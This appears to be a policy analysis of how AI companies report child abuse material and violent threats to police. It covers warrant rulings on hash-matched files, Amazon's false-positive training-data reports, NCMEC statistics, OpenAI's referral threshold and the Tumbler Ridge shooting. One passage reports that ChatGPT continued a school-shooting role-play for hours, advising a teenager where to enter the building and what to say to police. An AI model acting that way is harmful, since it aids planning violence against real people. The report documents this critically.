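Since then, the Ninth Circuit (2021), the Second Circuit (2024) and the Fourth Circuit (March 2026) have ruled that police need a warrant to open a file identified only by a hash match. In the Ninth Circuit case, United States v. Wilson, Google's software had matched email attachments to known images. An officer opened them and used what he saw to get a search warrant. The court held that he had learned important new information from files nobody at Google had viewed, and it threw out the conviction.

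The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled the other way in 2018 and 2020, and the Eleventh Circuit (2026) joined them in July. *CA11* (2026), a post on a Fourth Amendment law blog, quotes its reasoning at length. A Google employee looks at an image, decides that it is child pornography and adds its hash to a database. When the same hash turns up in someone's account, the computer match only saves a person from looking at the same picture again. The court concluded that this process gave the virtual certainty that Jacobsen requires.

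The courts disagree about what the private search uncovered. The Eleventh Circuit says it uncovered the picture itself, so opening a second copy of the same file reveals nothing new. The other courts treat each user's file as a separate closed container. They also regard Fourth Amendment rights as personal, so a company's look at one person's copy does not remove another person's privacy in theirs. The Eleventh Circuit is more persuasive about what police are likely to find, because two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But the other courts are right that an officer learns much less from Google's category label for an image than from the image itself.

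State courts face the same question. In a Wisconsin case, Snapchat's software flagged a video, and a state Justice Department employee was the first person to view it, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) reports that the state supreme court found no violation and describes the ruling as narrow. The defendant's lawyers at Joseph F. Owens, LLC (2026) asked the US Supreme Court in April to take the case. Wisconsin initially declined to respond, but the court requested a response and the state filed its opposition in June, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket.

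Courts can admit evidence even when police break the warrant rule, as in the Fourth Circuit case, *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (FindLaw). In September 2019 Google's software matched 156 files in a Google Drive account, and a Google reviewer opened 31 of them. The report went to the wrong Virginia county, and about six months passed before an investigator there subpoenaed the internet provider and found that the address was in another city. A detective in that city opened at least three files that nobody at Google or NCMEC had viewed, and she described them in her applications for two search warrants.

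The search of the home in October 2020 found nothing. The couple who lived there said their adult son had moved to North Carolina, where he later let police search his phone and laptop. Police found four deleted abuse videos, and he confessed. Officers also recovered over a thousand images and videos from two drives in his apartment.

The Fourth Circuit ruled that the detective had needed a warrant to open the three files, but it allowed the evidence because too much had happened between her search and the discovery of the drives. The man was sentenced to eight years in prison. The detective could probably have avoided needing a warrant by instead opening some of the 31 files that Google's reviewer had already seen. She could have identified them because Google's reports indicate whether an employee has opened a file.

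Courts also tend to admit evidence when officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully, but this good-faith exception may help prosecutors less as the law becomes clearer. A Virginia detective who opens an unviewed file today goes against a 2026 Fourth Circuit ruling that did not exist when the detective acted in 2020.

### Files that only a classifier flagged

The dispute over hash matching is about images that someone has already seen. Kumari notes that a classifier can also flag new images. If no employee opens an image that Grok has just generated, the police officer who opens it may be the first person other than the user to see it.

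The Eleventh Circuit's argument would therefore be hard to extend to a classifier, because no person would have viewed the image before the computer flagged it. Classifiers are also much less accurate than hash matching. In fal's test of OpenAI's classifier, only 72 percent of the high-confidence flags proved to be new CSAM. A tool that may be wrong about one image in four does not provide virtual certainty, so police would probably need a warrant even in the circuits that let them open hash-matched files without one.

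The closest ruling came in July 2026 from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. FindLaw's *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* describes how Google's video-matching software sent NCMEC 19 reports on one user in October 2020, covering about 220 files that no employee had viewed. The software can flag a slightly altered copy or a video that matches only in part. The judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and they declined to do so themselves. An image flagged by a classifier is a harder case for the government because it may not match any known file.

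Prosecutors could respond that the classifier searched the image, so the private search was complete before police became involved. But the classifier produces only a score, so an officer who opens the image learns what it shows, which is the kind of new information that troubled the Ninth Circuit in Wilson.

Getting a warrant should not be very difficult, though, because police need only probable cause, a much lower standard than virtual certainty. In the D.C. case, a detective had already opened three or four of the videos when a prosecutor advised him to apply for a warrant to view them. He left what he had seen out of the application. The magistrate judge agreed that the application established probable cause but refused to sign the warrant because he thought police didn't need one. The detective then opened all the files, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction partly because he had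 relied on the judge in good faith.

A classifier flag with a 72 percent success rate would probably also meet the probable cause standard, as long as the warrant application explains how accurate the tool is, which police would need the AI provider's help to do. In the 2026 Virginia case, the Fourth Circuit complained that the record contained nothing about how often Google's hashing made mistakes, and a court would have more reason to ask about a classifier's error rate.

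A company can instead have an employee look at each image before reporting it, as xAI did in Parkland. This costs money and exposes staff to disturbing material, but it lets police open the same images without a warrant. In Bucks County, WPXI and The Philadelphia Inquirer describe xAI's reports as automated. The coverage does not specify whether the software used hashes or a classifier, or whether anyone at xAI opened the 37 files. If nobody did, the defense could argue that detectives needed a warrant to view them. The D.C. Circuit's list of courts that have ruled on hash matches does not include the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, and a Third Circuit ruling would not bind a state court anyway.

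## Amazon's 1.1 million reports that police could not use

xAI's reports gave police an account to trace. Amazon filed about eight times as many CyberTipline reports as xAI in 2025, and nearly all of them had no account behind them, because they concerned files Amazon had gathered from the public web to train AI models. NCMEC told Senator Grassley that none of these reports was actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Amazon has since withdrawn 99.6 percent of them as false alarms.

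### How Amazon's scan worked

Developers train AI models on large collections of text and images, much of it copied from public websites, including some images of child sexual abuse. Training on these images may make a model better at sexualizing photographs of real children. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, which republishes a Bloomberg investigation from January 2026, names Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that check their training data for such images. Google and OpenAI had found and reported some suspected cases, while Anthropic had reported none.

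Amazon used hash matching to scan billions of publicly available items. It removed the matches before training began and reported them to NCMEC through a dedicated account, Amazon AI Services. That account filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn, and 1,098,047 in 2025, according to Amazon.

In most of the court cases on hash matching, a match meant that two files were almost certainly identical. Amazon seems to have used a looser kind of matching, because it told Bloomberg that it had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold", and exact matching has no threshold. A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar fingerprints, so it can still match a photograph after someone has cropped or resized it. The company decides how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but also more pictures that have nothing to do with abuse.

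Amazon used a very loose matching setting. When people eventually reviewed the matches, they confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and rejected 1,093,671, about 250 false alarms for every confirmed match.

That makes sense for cleaning a training set, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions hardly affects the model, while leaving abuse images in might. But Amazon sent the same matches to NCMEC, apparently before anyone had looked at them. The law probably did not require this, since the duty to report depends on actual knowledge. It does encourage over-reporting, however, because companies can be fined for willfully failing to report but not for reporting too much. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had predicted this kind of over-reporting.

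### No user, no file and no source

When Amazon reported a picture copied from a website, it had no email or IP address to include, because the person who posted the picture was another company's user. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on. It had set up a separate account for these reports so that they would not dilute its others.

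NCMEC responds that other companies did better with the same kind of data. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that those companies made few training-data reports and gave more detail about where the material came from. Amazon must have had each file and its hash, at least briefly, but NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the company's reports contained neither. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had deliberately designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the content or the user.

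Amazon could not have named a suspect, but it could have sent more information than it did. Amazon (2026) comes close to conceding this in an April letter to Grassley, writing that it had since found the available web addresses for the confirmed files and given them to NCMEC.

Even without a suspect, a web address lets NCMEC ask the site to take the picture down. NCMEC says it sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025 and that the average image or video came down in 2.6 days. Police can also subpoena the site for any details it kept about whoever posted the picture. Neither was possible while Amazon's reports arrived without addresses.

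The missing files may have done more harm than the missing addresses. If Amazon had attached the files, NCMEC's analysts could have opened a few dozen and seen that nearly all were innocuous. NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026, about a week before Bloomberg's story. By Amazon's account, its 2024 warning was about missing information, not wrong matches. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, which makes the delay harder to understand.

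### The "Generative AI" checkbox

Under the technical instructions for NCMEC's reporting form, companies should tick the single "Generative AI" checkbox only for files they believe are AI-generated, but companies use it more loosely. Amazon ticked it for files found in training data, and told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

The consequences were public and lasted for months. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, up from 67,000 in all of 2024, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. About 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, or 78 percent, came from Amazon. According to Techdirt, the newspaper issued a correction a day later saying that the figure also included attempts to create such material, but this was still wrong about most of the reports.

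Pfefferkorn found the same mistake in a press release for a Senate bill, which cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. NCMEC could have prevented some of this, because it already knew that companies used the box in different ways when she and her colleagues interviewed its staff in February 2025. In a blog post later that year, NCMEC called the increase alarming and gave no breakdown.

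The first attempts to correct the record after Bloomberg's story were also wrong. Pfefferkorn and Techdirt both described the 380,000 reports as matches to known abuse images of real victims, though they warned that some might be false positives. Amazon's review then showed that almost all of them were. If the first half of 2025 was typical of the year, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports concerned CSAM of any kind.

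A month after Bloomberg's story, Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to NCMEC that its staff had described AI-related cases as "skyrocketing", and still gave as an example 440,419 reports in the first half of 2025, most of which were presumably Amazon's. The letter cites the Bloomberg story, but on a different point.

Pfefferkorn wants NCMEC to replace the checkbox with options that specify what AI had to do with the report. NCMEC replied that it had begun rebuilding its reporting systems, which would take several years, and that even a good form depends on what companies put in it. Both have a point. The existing form has a free-text box where Amazon's software could have added the same sentence about training data to every report.

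### The rest of the 1.5 million

Amazon's reports made up about 73 percent of the 1.5 million that NCMEC linked to generative AI in 2025. The breakdown NCMEC published in March 2026 adds up to about 70,000 fewer reports than its own total. NCMEC has since removed Amazon's reports from its *Generative AI (GAI)* page and revised the figures. Nearly all the numbers in the table are minimums, because NCMEC gives them as "more than" a stated number.

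| AI-linked reports for 2025 | March 2026 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1,100,000 | Removed |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an upload and a text prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, no text prompt included | 145,000 | 145,000 |
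| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| NCMEC's total | 1,500,000 | 400,000 |

Only the "unclear" category grew, and it grew by almost exactly the amount missing in March, so the unexplained 70,000 were probably reports too vague to classify. That would put half of the remaining 400,000 in this category. The breakdown seems to omit Amazon's 4,376 confirmed finds along with its false alarms, since including the finds would have raised the training-data figure above 16,000.

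The 145,000 reports without a text prompt are the hardest to interpret. In March, NCMEC described these users as altering or manipulating CSAM files. Its revised page uses the broader phrase "engage or alter" and says the reports had no text prompts "included". People who upload a picture to a chatbot usually type something with it, so many of these reports may come from companies that left the prompt out. Some users may have asked for a description of an abuse image rather than a new image. Possessing the original would still be a crime, but these reports are poor evidence of how much abuse material people make with AI.

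NCMEC nevertheless adds them to the two categories above them in the table and counts 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. Only 7,000 of these clearly involve users possessing finished AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn had concluded in January that there were very few reports of AI-generated CSAM, based partly on McNulty's remark that companies other than Amazon had sent "really, really small volumes" of AI-related reports. McNulty is very unlikely to have meant all AI-related reports, because OpenAI alone filed tens of thousands in the first half of 2025. She may have been talking about training data.

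The checkbox led people to overestimate the AI-generated material in Amazon's reports, but other companies failed to label most of the AI-generated files they sent. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had labeled just over 11,000. Amazon's reports probably don't affect the companies' count, because they had no files to label.

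### What police need from a report

xAI shows how much difference the missing details can make. It filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and more than 90 percent were at first unusable because they had too little information about the user. NCMEC met xAI's staff and then took the problem to X Corp., after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller user information, including locations. xAI could repair its reports because it had users to identify.

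Police first need a location, and Invoke AI gave no usable one in any of its 2,838 reports for 2025. An IP address usually helps, but internet companies sometimes give many customers the same address, and police then also need the port number to help single out one connection. Meta, Snapchat and Roblox promised to add port numbers to their reports after Grassley wrote to them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

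Police also need information that links the account to a person. xAI's reports now include the subscriber's name, date of birth, email address and login or registration IP address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

Finally, a report should help police work out what crime, if any, took place. xAI now includes the prompt used to generate an image. Snapchat has begun adding evidence that a user knew a child's age, which can matter to a charge of enticement.

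A report can have all the expected fields and still be of little use. When police gave NCMEC feedback on Snapchat reports, they said they could not act on more than 80 percent of them, sometimes because the information "was not useful". Officers may be more likely to send feedback about bad reports, so the figure for all Snapchat reports could be lower. According to The Washington Times, police closed 28 percent of Facebook reports and 36 percent of Instagram reports because the reports lacked the information needed to open an investigation. NCMEC's count of 18.8 million "referrals" for 2025 therefore probably overstates how many reports police could use.

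Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, and it sends NCMEC the file, its filename and the URL where Amazon found it. If the share of matches that are genuine stays near the 2025 level, Amazon AI Services will file a few thousand reports a year instead of a million. These reports still won't identify a suspect, so an arrest would depend on what records the original website has on the person who posted the file.

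## When providers report threats of violence

US federal law requires providers to report child sexual abuse images but lets them decide whether to report threats of violence. Each company therefore sets its own threshold for referring threats to law enforcement, and OpenAI loosened its own sometime between the summer of 2025 and February 2026.

### What US law allows

The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, section 2702(b)(8), lets a provider alert the authorities when it believes that "any person" is in danger of death or serious injury. That includes the user, so the exception also seems to cover someone about to attempt suicide. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although the law did not prohibit such referrals.

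The emergency exception limits what a provider can send. In FindLaw's text of the Act, it covers only communications "relating to the emergency", which will rarely mean the whole account. It also limits how far a company can lower its threshold for reporting. If reviewers find a user disturbing but don't believe that anyone is in danger now, the exception would not cover a report, and the Act would generally prohibit disclosing the user's content unless another exception applied. The company might argue that the user consented by accepting its privacy policy, but a court might not accept that as consent.

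In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI over a school shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge, arguing that the company should have warned police about the shooter. The province is trying to establish a duty that the statute does not impose. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company.

### Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act

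European law goes much further. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU regulation on online services, applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The service then "shall promptly inform" the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and provide all the relevant information it has. *What is the notification obligation pursuant to Article 18*, by Germany's federal criminal police (BKA), reproduces the wording. German law makes the BKA the central office for these reports. According to the BKA, the duty took effect in August 2023 for the largest platforms and in February 2024 for all other hosts.

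Article 18 sets a low threshold for reporting because it requires only suspicion. The crime need not be imminent and may already have happened, so a user's confession to an old stabbing could fall under the article. If Article 18 covers chatbots, OpenAI would have to report a conversation typed in Lyon even if it could lawfully choose not to report the same conversation typed in Ohio.

Whether Article 18 covers them depends on the definition of hosting: storing information that users provide, at their request. An online forum clearly does this. ChatGPT is a harder case because people use it to get answers rather than store information, and they don't provide those answers. But ChatGPT also saves users' past conversations, and in a threat case the user typed the words that matter. The argument that Article 18 covers saved chats therefore seems the stronger one.

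OpenAI's conduct suggests the same conclusion but doesn't settle the matter. Its EU transparency report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, the catalog of custom chatbots called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. In the cover letter, OpenAI describes how it handles notices under Article 16, which applies to hosting services, but doesn't say which of its products are hosting services. The letter doesn't mention Article 18, but that omission is weak evidence because the Act doesn't require providers to publish a count of Article 18 reports.

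Anthropic publishes EU transparency reports for "certain features of Claude.ai" that fall within the Act. It may therefore regard ordinary conversations with Claude as outside the Act, in which case Article 18 would not apply to a threat made in one.

In a questionnaire reproduced in BSA's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA*, the European Commission described Article 18 as "open for interpretation in certain areas", including which crimes count and what information a provider has to send. The Commission collected answers from November 2025 to January 2026. According to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026), it also asked how providers work out which country's police to tell. When that is unclear, Article 18 has the provider tell the police in the country where it is established. For OpenAI that is probably Ireland, because an Irish company serves its users in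 the European Economic Area.

### OpenAI's threshold in 2025

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a post about users in mental distress, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. If the team found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement".

Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were incensed to learn that OpenAI scanned conversations and might call the police. Six months later, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, critics instead faulted OpenAI for not telling the police when it banned the shooter's account in June 2025.

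OpenAI has since described the 2025 standard in two other ways. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. A spokeswoman described the standard to The Wall Street Journal as "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

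Someone can be dangerous without a plan, so reviewers who look for planning will miss people they would catch if they looked for risk instead. OpenAI's later changes suggest that its reviewers mostly looked for planning.

### How OpenAI loosened it

According to O'Leary's letter of February 26, 2026, OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Reviewers had presumably given a lot of weight to those details before, which together amount to a fairly complete plan. The advice from mental health and behavioral experts was also new.

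OpenAI's main standard barely changed, since it still asks whether a risk is imminent and credible, but OpenAI changed what evidence can satisfy it. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account that it banned but did not report in June 2025. She dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the shooting on February 10.

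By April 2026 OpenAI had also changed its wording from saying that it "may" refer a case to saying that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This is still company policy, which OpenAI can change at any time.

The looser criteria are hard to reconcile with the word "imminent". If a user never mentions timing, reviewers have to use other signs, such as rising anger or a recent gun purchase, to infer that violence is close. OpenAI's April wording covers a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence", which is a much weaker standard than an imminent risk.

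According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, Canada's AI minister replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments. The justice minister had threatened legislation if OpenAI did not change quickly.

### The meeting about ten cases

The best account of how OpenAI applied its old threshold is Wells's Wall Street Journal story, *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Mint retells the story at length.

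In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to settle the criteria for referrals, working from about ten cases. The company was then making roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year, and the investigators wanted to make far more. The lawyers argued for more user privacy, a view that chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly also expressed inside the company. OpenAI said it was concerned that too much enforcement could itself do harm, for instance when police arrive unannounced at a young person's home and frighten the family.

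In one case, OpenAI told the police about a Tennessee high school student whose chats looked like preparation for a school shooting.

Employees also debated whether to report a teenager in Texas, and OpenAI did not report him. After school, he would ask ChatGPT to role-play a shooting in which he killed his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of his school, and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing along with their boyfriends. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours, suggesting where to enter the building, describing the victims he would meet, and advising him on what to say when the police arrived.

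The retelling does not give the leaders' reason for not reporting the Texas case. The most likely reason is that the teenager said it was a fantasy. He had supplied a target and apparently a weapon, so if reviewers were looking for target, means and timing, only the timing was missing. The case is therefore a good test of the looser criteria, which seem to require reporting him. As far as the employees knew, he had not committed any violence, but the decision could still have been wrong, because a teenager can be a serious risk and never act.

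Some of the people who described these events were frustrated with OpenAI, so their account may be one-sided, and the company's lawyers might describe the events differently. Still, the account is consistent with O'Leary's letter, in which OpenAI concedes that its criteria used to be stricter.

### From 30 a year to 200 a quarter

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. If it previously made 15 to 30 a year, its annualized rate rose about 27-fold or more.

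ChatGPT's audience did not grow nearly that fast. Better detection could explain part of the rise, and so could a difference in counting, since the earlier figure comes from a leak and the later one from the company. But the looser threshold is probably the main cause. Police contact OpenAI about emergencies much less often than OpenAI contacts them. OpenAI lists 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026.

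OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo found that the company supported this claim with links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about the Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend. Two cases out of more than 200 are weak evidence about the rest. OpenAI did not disclose which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest.

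It is also unclear who now makes the decision. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, testified in November 2026 to a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls at a dance class. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, he said that experts on the legal team make the judgment calls. If so, the department that argued for privacy in 2025 is now making many times as many referrals. However, HeadTopics is an aggregator, and its article puts the Tumbler Ridge shooting in the wrong month, so the claim about the legal team needs a better source.

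OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report covering July to December 2026. It has promised to include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of account bans. To judge OpenAI's threshold for referrals, readers would need to know what police found when they followed them up, not just how many there were.

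OpenAI is also adding responses that do not involve the police. According to Constantin, since July 2026 it has alerted parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. It is working on a similar alert for accounts it pauses. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house, which OpenAI usually can't find out. An alert doesn't help if the parent is the intended victim or if the teenager never linked the account.

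### What other companies promise

Anthropic's published rule is broader than OpenAI's. Under a privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, the company may share personal data with the authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. The harm need not be imminent, and serious damage to property is enough. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a LessWrong post, complains in its subtitle that good faith replaces a warrant.

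The critic overstates how much changed. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already allowed disclosure when the company found it necessary "to protect the health and safety of you or any other person". US providers covered by the Stored Communications Act have also not needed a warrant to report an emergency, because the Act has an emergency exception. The critic has a better case about threats to property, which that exception does not cover.

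Anthropic is stricter when the police approach it. It tells users that it answers government requests only with valid legal process, except in an emergency that may result in "imminent physical harm or death". It also commits more firmly to reporting child abuse than threats. According to the text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, the company "will report to relevant authorities" when it detects CSAM or an attempt to entice a child.

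For comparison, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes Meta's general privacy policy, which allows Meta to share information with law enforcement where "reasonably necessary" to prevent death or imminent harm, and to deal with fraud and other illegal activity. The page also quotes Google's notice for YouTube Kids, under which Google "will share" a user's information if it has a "good-faith belief" that it has grounds to. That notice does not cover Gemini.

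| Rule | Is a report required? | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency exception | No | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury |
| EU Article 18 | Yes, for hosting services | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | No, it "may refer" | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Company policy is to notify police | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
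| Anthropic, July 2026 | No | Good-faith belief that sharing is needed to prevent serious harm to a person or property |
| Meta | No | Belief that sharing is needed to prevent death or imminent harm |

Privacy policies are a poor guide to what companies do, though. Companies write them to keep their options open, and may hardly ever use the broad permissions they give themselves. OpenAI's leaders could have reported the Texas teenager in 2025 under their existing rule if they had judged the threat imminent.

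### Would a lower threshold help?

The case for reporting more is that someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot the date, so a company that waits for one will miss some attackers. Missing an attacker may lead to several deaths, while a mistaken referral may waste an officer's afternoon. A referral is also only a tip, which the police can investigate and drop.

The main argument on the other side is that attackers are so rare that even a very good detector will mostly flag harmless people. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are preparing an attack. A classifier flags 90 of those 100, but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, or about 100,000 people. Fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would be preparing an attack.

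Human reviewers then go through the flags, and the company has to decide how strict their threshold for referral should be. In this invented example, the company refers 60 of the dangerous users under a strict threshold and 80 under a loose one.

| Invented example | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users referred | 60 | 80 |
| Harmless users referred | 500 | 5,000 |
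| Referrals for each dangerous user found | About 9 | About 64 |

With the loose threshold, the provider reports 20 more dangerous people to the police and 4,500 more harmless ones, or 225 false alarms for each additional dangerous person. The ratio would change with different numbers, but each further cut in the threshold usually adds more false alarms per dangerous person than the last, because the provider is already reporting the clearest cases.

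Whether 225 false alarms are too many depends on what the police do with them. If an officer checks a name against gun licenses and earlier calls and then closes the file, that many may be acceptable. If armed officers go to 225 homes, some of those visits will go badly. The OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who became attached to a ChatGPT persona and threatened OpenAI's staff. Police shot him dead during a violent episode. The entry gives no indication that OpenAI had called them, but a lower threshold for reporting would send police to more people in his condition.

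The term "false alarm" is also too simple. A user who never meant to attack anyone may still be stalking a former partner or need urgent psychiatric care, and a visit might help. The Texas teenager's case would count as a false alarm so far, but many parents at his school would probably want someone to have checked on him.

Companies often add that the police could not handle the volume of reports. In November 2026 YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that the authorities would be "inundated" if YouTube reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's lawyer asked him whether he was seriously suggesting that the police would not want to receive information about hate speech, incitement to violence and weapons. YouTube's point is fair for hate speech in general,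 most of which threatens nobody in particular. But it hardly applies to OpenAI's present practice, because two referrals a day, spread over several countries, are too few to overwhelm the police. OpenAI could make ten times as many referrals before they became a serious burden, although their quality would probably fall.

A legal duty to report threats would be more likely than a voluntary threshold to overwhelm the police with reports. Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, argues that companies under such a duty would report far too much. Amazon's million mistaken CSAM reports suggest that he is right to worry. Diab also expects users to lose trust in chatbots. Some people with violent thoughts may feel calmer after typing them out, or may take a chatbot's advice to see a doctor. They would be the most likely to stop talking to it if they expected a police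 visit. No one knows how many such people there are.

Diab also objects that an AI provider knows too little. It sees a lot of violent fiction and angry venting, and has no medical or police records to compare them with. He notes that in the Tumbler Ridge case, the police and mental health services already knew about the shooter's psychiatric history and about concerns over guns, while OpenAI had only the conversations. He concludes that prevention should focus on mental health and crisis services.

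The same facts can support the opposite conclusion, because a referral would have let the police consider the recent conversations alongside the history they already had. OpenAI did not have that history, and neither could judge the danger as well as someone who had both.

Some people have proposed an independent digital safety commission that would review worrying cases before they go to the police. It could keep harmless users out of police files and would take the decision away from a company concerned about its reputation. Diab objects that the commission would still depend on companies reading private conversations on a large scale. That is true, but OpenAI already does this under its current rules, so the commission would change who sees flagged conversations more than how many the company scans.

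## Tumbler Ridge: an account banned but not reported

Tumbler Ridge is a town of 2,700 people in the Rocky Mountains of British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old resident, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people there and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over violent content but not told the police. The case has led to an apology from the company's chief executive, dozens of legal claims, and pressure for a Canadian law on chatbots.

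### The review in June 2025

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account in June 2025 for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities" (The Independent, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*). According to O'Leary, human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police.

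*Canada summons OpenAI executives on shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*, in The Straits Times, summarizes what anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal. Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. They agreed that she had broken the rules, and some urged the company to contact the police. OpenAI closed the account but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral.

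British Columbia gives a harsher account in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, and that OpenAI's leaders rejected the advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the allegation yet. OpenAI can defend the outcome as a close call if its staff were divided, but if managers overruled reviewers who agreed with each other, it will have to explain why the managers knew better than the people who had studied the conversations.

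Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, said OpenAI had made "an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting*. But by OpenAI's account, its staff applied the company's existing threshold. If that is true, the threshold was more at fault than the staff, and other reviewers might well have reached the same result.

### The shooting and the second account

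Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant. Another 27 people were injured, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Some reports give a death toll of nine, which includes the shooter.

After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the RCMP with information about her and her use of ChatGPT. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second account after the ban, and it reported that account to the police too.

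OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who come back, but it missed her, so she was able to use ChatGPT again even though the company had judged her too violent to keep as a customer. A ban can stop a chatbot from helping someone plan an attack, and it may show the user that somebody has noticed, but it can't remove guns from the user's home or alert anyone who could.

The public learned about the 2025 review on February 20, ten days after the shooting, when The Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the reports "deeply disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's senior safety executives to Ottawa. They met him and three other ministers on February 24.

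### The letter of February 26

O'Leary's letter to Solomon two days later confirmed the flag, the human review, the ban, the decision not to refer, and the second account. It also made four commitments:

- OpenAI would keep strengthening its criteria for referrals, working with the Canadian government and outside experts, and would be transparent about its reports to police.
- It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
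- ChatGPT would direct users in distress to help in their own country or region, such as a local helpline.
- OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous, and would periodically reassess how sensitive its automated detection of violence should be.

None of these commitments includes a deadline or a number, so outsiders will find most of them hard to check. The direct contacts are the most concrete. They also suggest that a referral in June 2025 might have taken longer to reach the right officers than it would today.

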